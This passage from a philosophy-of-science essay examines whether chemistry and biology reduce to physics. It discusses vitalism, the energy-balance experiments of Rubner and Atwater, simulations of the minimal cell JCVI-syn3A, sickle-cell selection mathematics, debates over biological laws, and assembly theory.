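Franklin and Seifert address why the full equation does not single out a molecular shape, but they acknowledge that they leave open what justifies the particular assumptions chemists make when they move to fixed nuclei. Fortin and Lombardi (2021), in *Is the problem of molecular structure just the quantum measurement problem?*, consider them too optimistic and hold that solving the measurement problem would not be enough to account for structure as chemists understand it. Esser, in *Relational Quantum Mechanics,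 Causal Composition, and Molecular Structure*, explains what might be missing. Interactions shape molecules, but for the most part nobody has a detailed account of how, so choosing an interpretation of quantum mechanics does not yet explain how atoms form an organised whole. *Reframing the Reduction Emergence Debate around Chemistry* argues that the debate cannot advance until philosophers analyse what molecular structure is.

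The molecules for which people have solved the full equation give no reason to think that the calculation would come out wrong for larger ones. The critics are right that the details are missing for large molecules. Nobody has solved the full equation for ethanol, and a chemist who wants its boiling point still looks it up or uses an approximate model.

At least one form of Hendry's proposal could be tested. If a molecule's structure settles what the basic laws leave open, even without any surroundings, then combinations of two shapes should not occur in isolated molecules above some size or degree of complexity. Hendry does not specify this threshold. Ammonia, with four atoms, is below it, since its nitrogen passes back and forth at the rate that quantum mechanics implies. Experimenters could prepare a heavier molecule, shielded from gas and light, in an equal combination of its left- and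 right-handed forms, and see whether it settles into one of them faster than its surroundings can explain.

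## Biology: living cells and natural selection

Broad considered life separately from chemistry. Silver chloride is a compound of elements, and he suggested that a living body might be a compound of compounds, with a law of its own that nobody could work out from chemistry. Quantum mechanics could then correctly describe sugar in a flask but not sugar in a liver cell. In the chapter *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad also explained that a "Biological Mechanist" need only hold that everything characteristic of a living body's behaviour follows, in theory, from its structure and from the properties that its chemicals show in isolation or in non-living wholes. Biologists can test that without solving Schrödinger's equation for a liver, by measuring the chemicals outside the body and checking whether the measurements still hold inside it.

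### A vital substance or a vital law

People who believed that life has its own rules were called vitalists. Broad called them *Substantial Vitalists* if they believed in a special component such as an entelechy, and *Emergent Vitalists* if they believed only in an emergent law of life. He thought Driesch was a Substantial Vitalist and the physiologist J. S. Haldane an Emergent one, though he admitted he might have misclassified both.

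Driesch became a vitalist because of an experiment. In 1891 he shook apart the two cells of a sea urchin embryo that had just divided for the first time. If each cell had held the machinery for half an animal, it should have grown into half a larva. Instead each grew into a whole larva, smaller than usual. Driesch argued that no machine can be cut in two and leave two complete machines, and that an entelechy must therefore direct the growth.

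Biologists now have an ordinary explanation. Each of the two cells has a complete copy of the animal's DNA, and cells in an embryo take on different roles according to the chemical signals around them. When half the embryo is missing, the signals change and the remaining cells take on all the roles. Broad was right to suspect that even a small fragment of an organism might contain enough structure for this.

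Emergent vitalism is harder to test because it adds no ingredient to look for, but it does imply that chemicals may behave differently outside a living thing. Louis Pasteur had held that only living cells could ferment sugar. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner ground up yeast, pressed out the juice and found that it still turned sugar into alcohol, although it contained no living cells. Biochemists have since studied thousands of the body's reactions outside living cells.

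### Dogs and people in a box

A more general test is to compare the energy an animal takes in with the energy it gives off or stores. If living matter had its own source of energy, or made energy disappear, the totals would not match. Physicists had already established the conservation of energy for lifeless things, but Henry Armsby, an American expert on animal feeding, insisted in *Principles of Animal Nutrition* (1903) that the law needed a separate test for animals. Living matter has different properties from dead matter, he wrote, so nobody could rule out special forces in it without experiments.

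Early evidence seemed to contradict the law. Around 1780 Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace found that a guinea pig gave off 31.8 Calories of heat (the Calories on food labels), while the carbon dioxide it breathed out accounted for only 25.4. Later experimenters with better equipment also measured more heat than they could account for, and some physiologists looked for further sources, such as the friction of the blood. Armsby explains that the calculations had treated the body as if it burned pure carbon and hydrogen, but it burns fats, proteins and carbohydrates, which release different amounts of heat.

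The German physiologist Max Rubner corrected this in the 1890s. He kept dogs in a closed chamber that measured their heat and collected the air they breathed out, and calculated how much heat they should have produced:

1. The nitrogen in the urine and faeces shows how much protein a dog has broken down, since fat contains no nitrogen.
2. The carbon that protein does not account for must have come mostly from fat.
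3. Burning samples of protein and fat in the laboratory shows how much heat each gives.
4. The dog does not burn protein completely, so the heat still available in its waste has to come off the total. According to Lusk, in *The Elements of the Science of Nutrition*, 100 grams of dried meat give 534.5 Calories in a laboratory burner but only about 400 in a dog.

Over 45 days of fasting and of various diets, the dogs should have produced 17,406 Calories, and the chamber measured 17,350. The total was off by 0.3%, though one two-day run was off by about 3%. Neswald, in *An American Physiologist Abroad*, credits Rubner with finally proving what Hermann von Helmholtz and his circle had asserted since the 1840s. However, Rubner estimated some quantities. For example, he assumed that the dogs burned only protein and fat, although they may also have used some stored carbohydrate.

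Wilbur Atwater and his colleagues in Connecticut measured nearly everything directly, in human subjects. A man lived for four days in a sealed room, eating beef, bread, milk and ginger snaps, and mostly reading and sleeping. Water running through pipes carried off his heat, and the experimenters kept the space around the room at the same temperature as the room to stop heat leaking through the walls. Atwater and Rosa, in *A New Respiration Calorimeter and Experiments on the Conservation of Energy* (1899), report that the instruments detected him turning over in bed. They had tested the room by running an electric heater in it and by burning alcohol, and both times the heat measurements were accurate to within about 0.1%.

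The man gave off 2,310 Calories a day, and his food should have provided 2,275. In another experiment, the subject pedalled a stationary bicycle that drove a dynamo and lit a lamp inside the room, and his energy intake and output differed by 2.7%. Atwater and Edward Rosa thought their results came close to demonstrating the law of conservation of energy but did not quite do so.

By 1902 Atwater and Francis Benedict had results from thirty experiments, which Armsby tabulates. Each figure below is the sum of the daily averages from those experiments.

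| Experiments | Calories expected | Calories measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 at rest | 47,387 | 47,552 | +0.35% |
| 9 with physical work | 32,956 | 32,748 | −0.63% |
| All 30 | 80,343 | 80,300 | −0.05% |

The last figure makes the experiments look more accurate than they were, because errors in opposite directions cancelled. Single experiments were typically off by about 2%, and by as much as 5%. The average of all thirty should still be accurate to about 0.4%. A hidden source that supplied even 1% of the body's energy, equivalent to less than two teaspoons of sugar a day, would probably have shown up.

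These results count against the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and others who had proposed an unknown form of energy in living things. They don't count against Driesch, who accepted the measurements of Rubner and Atwater and rejected any vital energy in *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908). Energy is a quantity, and entelechy, he wrote, "is order of relation and absolutely nothing else". He added that if the energy totals had not balanced, scientists would have postulated another form of stored energy, so for him no result could have counted either way. *The Science of Life*, a popular book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, was therefore too quick to conclude from Atwater's figures that people and animals are "fundamentally mechanisms". A force that steers molecules without adding energy would leave the totals unchanged, as would McLaughlin's configurational forces.

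Driesch thought that entelechy, the supposed steering force, could suspend chemical changes that would otherwise take place and release them when the organism needed them. If so, reactions in a cell would run at different speeds from the same reactions in a test tube, so comparing the speeds would test his idea.

### A cell on a computer

Biochemists have measured how fast many reactions go in experiments on purified enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular reactions. With the speeds of all the reactions in one cell, someone could simulate the cell on a computer and see whether the simulation behaves like the real one. Even a common gut bacterium has more than 4,000 genes, so the chemist Zaida Luthey-Schulten and her colleagues at the University of Illinois chose a simpler bacterium, JCVI-syn3A. Other researchers had cut down its DNA until little remained beyond what it needs to grow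 and divide. It has 493 genes, 452 of which code for proteins.

Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, simulated its chemistry over a whole cell cycle. They supplied the model with:

- the shape of the cell and the positions of its ribosomes, which build proteins, from three-dimensional images of frozen cells
- the network of reactions by which the cell feeds itself, 98% of them backed by experiments or by what is known of the genes, according to the review *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*
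- the number of copies of each protein, from measurements on real cells
- the speed of each reaction, from measurements and estimates

A typical speed rule for an enzyme is

molecules processed per second = k × E × S / (K + S)

where E is the number of enzyme molecules and S the concentration of the substance they process. The constants k and K come from the laboratory. If an enzyme can process 100 molecules a second, the cell has 200 copies of it, and S equals K, then the cell processes 10,000 molecules a second. The computer applies rules like this to every reaction, updates the concentrations and repeats. Genes need a different treatment, because a cell has only one or two copies of each and chance matters. The computer draws random numbers to decide when a gene is read.

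The model produced the changing concentrations of the cell's substances and the flow through each reaction. It also showed how the cell divides its energy among its tasks and how growing imbalances slow the reading of genes and the making of proteins, though nobody had put these slowdowns in as rules.

Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, went on to simulate the cell in space as it copies its DNA, grows and splits in two. The model had to reproduce the cell's doubling in size before division, according to the University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). Simulating one 105-minute cycle took six days on two graphics processors, about 80 times longer than a real cell takes. Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* reports that 50 simulated cells matched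 real ones in how fast they doubled and copied their DNA. On average, they divided within about two minutes of when real cells do, according to Particle.news.

In Broad's terms, this is evidence for Biological Mechanism. The enzymes' speeds were mostly measured in test tubes, which are non-living wholes, and no equation in the model has a term for being alive. But the model's predictions also depend on data from living cells. The protein counts come from them, and the researchers used images of them to constrain how the simulated cell grows. A model with so many inputs can sometimes fit the data despite a mistake. The cell itself is also not fully understood. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*, which describes an earlier model, lists 91 of the 452 proteins as having unclear functions. A vital force that changed a few reactions slightly could therefore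 go unnoticed, though one that controlled the whole cell could not.

The simulation also does not derive life from quantum mechanics, because it uses measured reaction speeds. Calculating those speeds from quantum mechanics is possible but hard, because a reaction's speed depends exponentially on the height of the energy barrier it has to cross. At body temperature, an error of 4 kilojoules per mole, about 1% of the strength of a typical carbon–carbon bond, changes the speed nearly fivefold. In 2006 Frederik Claeyssens and colleagues calculated the barriers for two enzymes from quantum mechanics to about that accuracy. Nobody has done this for all the reactions in a cell.

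Another group is working upwards from the molecules. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes how to simulate the motion of everything in JCVI-syn3A by calculating the forces between small clusters of atoms. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model half as wide as the real cell, with 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 smaller molecules. Here too, the forces between clusters are partly fitted to experiments. So each step from electrons to a dividing cell has been tested separately, on different molecules, but no one has yet simulated all the steps together.

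### Sickle cells and the equation of selection

Few people now defend a vital force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008), most biologists and philosophers assume that organisms consist of nothing but molecules and their interactions. Many still think biology has laws of its own. McKenzie quotes the biologist Novikoff, who wrote in 1945 that "the laws describing the unique properties of each level are qualitatively distinct". Natural selection is the obvious candidate for such a law, and in sickle-cell disease both the chemistry and the selection are well understood.

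Everyone has two copies of the gene for one of the chains in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The usual version, A, and the sickle version, S, differ by a single letter of DNA. In S, that change puts the amino acid valine where the usual protein has glutamic acid. When oxygen is low, the altered haemoglobin molecules stick together in long fibres that bend the red blood cells out of shape. People with two S copies become seriously ill. People with one copy of each are usually healthy, and Anthony Allison found in the 1950s that they are less likely to die of malaria than people with two A copies.

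*Fitness* is the average number of children that people with a given pair of genes have, compared with the most successful pair. Suppose that in a place with malaria the fitness of AA is 0.9, of AS 1 and of SS 0.2. Let q be the share of S among all copies of the gene in the population, and p = 1 − q the share of A. If people mate at random, the following holds:

1. A copy of S has an A for its partner with probability p, and another S with probability q. Its average fitness is 1 × p + 0.2 × q, which equals 1 − 0.8q.
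2. A copy of A has an A for its partner with probability p, and an S with probability q. Its average fitness is 0.9 × p + 1 × q, which equals 1 − 0.1p.
3. The shares stop changing when the two averages are equal, so 0.8q = 0.1p.
4. Since p is 1 − q, this gives q = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11.

Whenever both versions exist, the share of S moves towards 11%. If it begins at 1%, it rises to about 1.1% in the next generation. If it begins at 30%, it falls to 26%. At 11%, about one child in five has one copy of S, and one in 81 has two copies and falls ill.

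Chemistry and malaria affect the equation only through the three fitness values. If malaria disappears, the fitness of AA rises to 1, the 0.1 becomes zero, and so does the equilibrium. Starting from 11%, the share of S would halve in about a dozen generations. The same equation applies to a gene in Welsh rats that protects against the poison warfarin but also makes the animals need more vitamin K. Researchers in the 1970s estimated the fitness of rats with no copies, one copy and two copies at 0.68, 1 and 0.37 where farmers used the poison, which gives an equilibrium of 0.32/(0.32 + 0.63), or 34%. This law is therefore another example of multiple realization, and like the others it doesn't change the rules the particles follow, so an archangel who followed every atom in a village could predict which children would survive malaria without using the concept of fitness.

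### Whether molecules explain heredity better

For decades, philosophers of biology argued mostly about genetics. Gregor Mendel and his successors had worked out the rules of inheritance by counting peas and flies. After Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, it seemed natural to say that molecular biology had reduced those rules, in Nagel's sense.

Philip Kitcher denied that the rules of genetics can be derived from molecular biology in his 1984 article "1953 and All That". He argued that no bridge law defines a gene in molecular terms, because no chemical description fits all genes and nothing else. His more interesting argument was that the derivation wouldn't help explain the rules even if someone produced it. For example, genes on different chromosomes pass to the offspring independently. When an organism makes eggs or sperm, its chromosomes line up in pairs, and one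 member of each pair goes to each new cell. With two pairs, there are four equally likely combinations. That would be true of any objects that pair up and separate at random, whatever held them together, and Kitcher thought that adding the chemistry would only obscure the reason.

C. Kenneth Waters replied in 1990 that molecular biology does improve on the older explanation. Mendelian geneticists assumed that chromosomes pair up, swap pieces and separate, and molecular biologists found out how. He also thought that molecular biology came closer to supplying the missing bridge law than Kitcher believed. Early geneticists could show that a *difference* in a gene causes a difference in a trait, such as eye colour in flies. Molecular biologists can say what the difference in the gene consists of, usually a change in a DNA sequence that changes a protein or how much of it a cell makes. Alex Rosenberg,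 especially in his book *Darwinian Reductionism* (2006), argued that an explanation which stops at pairs that separate is incomplete, because it leaves out why they separate, which can only be explained in terms of molecules.

The exceptions favour Waters and Rosenberg. Ring-shaped proteins hold paired chromosomes together until it is time to separate. As a woman's eggs age, these rings deteriorate and chromosomes sometimes go to the wrong cell, which is why Down syndrome, caused by an extra chromosome 21, is more common in the children of older mothers. The pairing account does not predict this. Kitcher is still right that the proteins add nothing to the explanation of why the four combinations are equally common. The three disagree about which explanation is better for which question, but none of them thought that the molecules in an egg cell break the laws of chemistry.

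### Accidents of evolution

John Beatty argued in 1995 that biology has no laws. In his view, every true generalization about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes something that evolution happened to produce and could undo. He put Mendel's rule that each of a parent's two gene copies has an equal chance of passing to a child in the second group. Some genes don't follow this rule. For example, a version of one fly gene, called Segregation Distorter, destroys the sperm that lack it, so males with one copy pass it on to more than 95% of their offspring.

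If the sickle gene had the same 95% transmission, and the three fitness values were unchanged, the 11% equilibrium would vanish. The share of S would rise in every generation until no A was left, although the whole population would then have the disease. So the sickle-cell calculation depends on Mendel's rule, which depends on how cells happen to divide. The genetic code, by which cells translate DNA into protein, is also an accident in Beatty's sense. Biologists once thought it was universal, but in JCVI-syn3A and its wild relatives, a three-letter sequence that marks the end of a protein in most organisms codes for an amino acid instead.

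Elliott Sober replied to Beatty in 1997 that even if a generalization holds only because of some earlier conditions, there may still be a law saying that *if* those conditions hold, the generalization follows. That law need not be an accident. Sober thought that models of selection are laws of this kind, and that they are mathematical truths, which can be known without observing any animals. His example was R. A. Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many sons as daughters. Every child has one father and one mother, so if a generation has 10 males and 20 females, the average male has twice as many children as the average female, and parents who have more sons will have more grandchildren. The advantage disappears only when the numbers are equal, provided that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

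In 2011 Marc Lange and Rosenberg objected that a claim about what causes what can't be true by mathematics alone. It took fieldwork to find out that the sickle gene protects against malaria. Their objection seems right about the fitness values, but Sober's point about the equation still holds. The equation must be true in any world with random mating, equal transmission and those three fitness values, even one with different physics. It is therefore independent of the basic laws, as arithmetic is, and could never conflict with them. Beatty's accidents don't threaten reductionism either. The basic laws allow other outcomes, and the earlier arrangement of particles settles which one occurred, as with the size of the Earth's orbit in Weinberg's account.

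### Proposals for new laws

Some scientists think that physics as it stands leaves out something general about how complex things arise. Abhishek Sharma, Leroy Cronin, Sara Walker and colleagues proposed *assembly theory* in *Nature* in 2023. It gives each object an *assembly index*, the smallest number of joining steps needed to make it from basic pieces, where anything already made can be used again. The word ABRACADABRA has an index of 7. Six steps build ABRACAD one letter at a time, passing through ABRA on the way, and the last step joins on a second ABRA. For a collection of objects the theory defines

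A = sum over kinds of object of e^a × (n − 1)/N

where a is the index of that kind, n is the number of copies and N is the total number of objects. One copy of a complicated thing contributes nothing, because it may be a fluke. Thousands of copies contribute a great deal, and Sharma and colleagues take a high value as a sign of selection. An earlier study by Cronin's group had found molecules with an index above about 15 only in samples that came from living things.

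Critics challenged both the measurement and the claim. Hector Zenil and his colleagues reported in 2024 that ordinary data-compression programs separate living from non-living samples at least as well as the index does, and argued that the index is essentially a form of compression. Proponents of the index replied that it and compression give different results. The mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated indices above 15 for some large molecular units in minerals, which no organism made. The biologist Johannes Jaeger objected that the theory measures a trace of selection without explaining how selection works.

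Even proponents of assembly theory write that it "does not alter the laws of physics". Someone who knew the arrangement of the atoms could, with enough computation, count the copies and work out every assembly index. The inference to selection also uses only ordinary probability. If a random process had one chance in ten of making the right join at each step, it would complete 15 steps correctly about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so many identical copies would need some other explanation. The right threshold depends on the chemistry, and the minerals suggest that 15 is not a safe one.

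Michael Wong, Hazen and colleagues went further in 2023 and proposed a law of nature that covers minerals and stars as well as organisms. It uses *functional information*, an idea from the biochemist Jack Szostak. An arrangement's functional information is −log₂ F bits, where F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform some function at least as well. For example, Szostak and Anthony Keefe made trillions of random proteins and found that about one in 10¹¹ could bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, so that ability corresponds to about 37 bits. The proposed law is that a system's functional information will increase if many of its arrangements undergo selection for some function.

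The law has exceptions that follow from the mathematics of selection. Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that selection cannot preserve a sequence if copying errors are too frequent. If a sequence has 1,000 letters and an error rate of 1% per letter, only about one copy in 23,000 is perfect. Unless it reproduces more than 23,000 times as fast as its mutants, it disappears even though selection favours it. With an error rate of 0.1%, a threefold advantage is enough. The law therefore needs a condition about copying errors, and with that condition it looks much like Sober's models, which are true because of what selection means.

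A bigger difficulty is that the proposed law doesn't specify which function to use. Robert Root-Bernstein objected in 2024 that evolution does not drive towards more information or complexity, and an experiment from 1967 shows why that is hard to settle. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put the RNA of a virus in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh tube, leaving little time for copying, which favoured the fastest copiers. After 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83% of its length and copied much faster, but it could no longer infect anything. Its functional information had gone up if the function is copying quickly in a tube, but down if the function is infecting cells.
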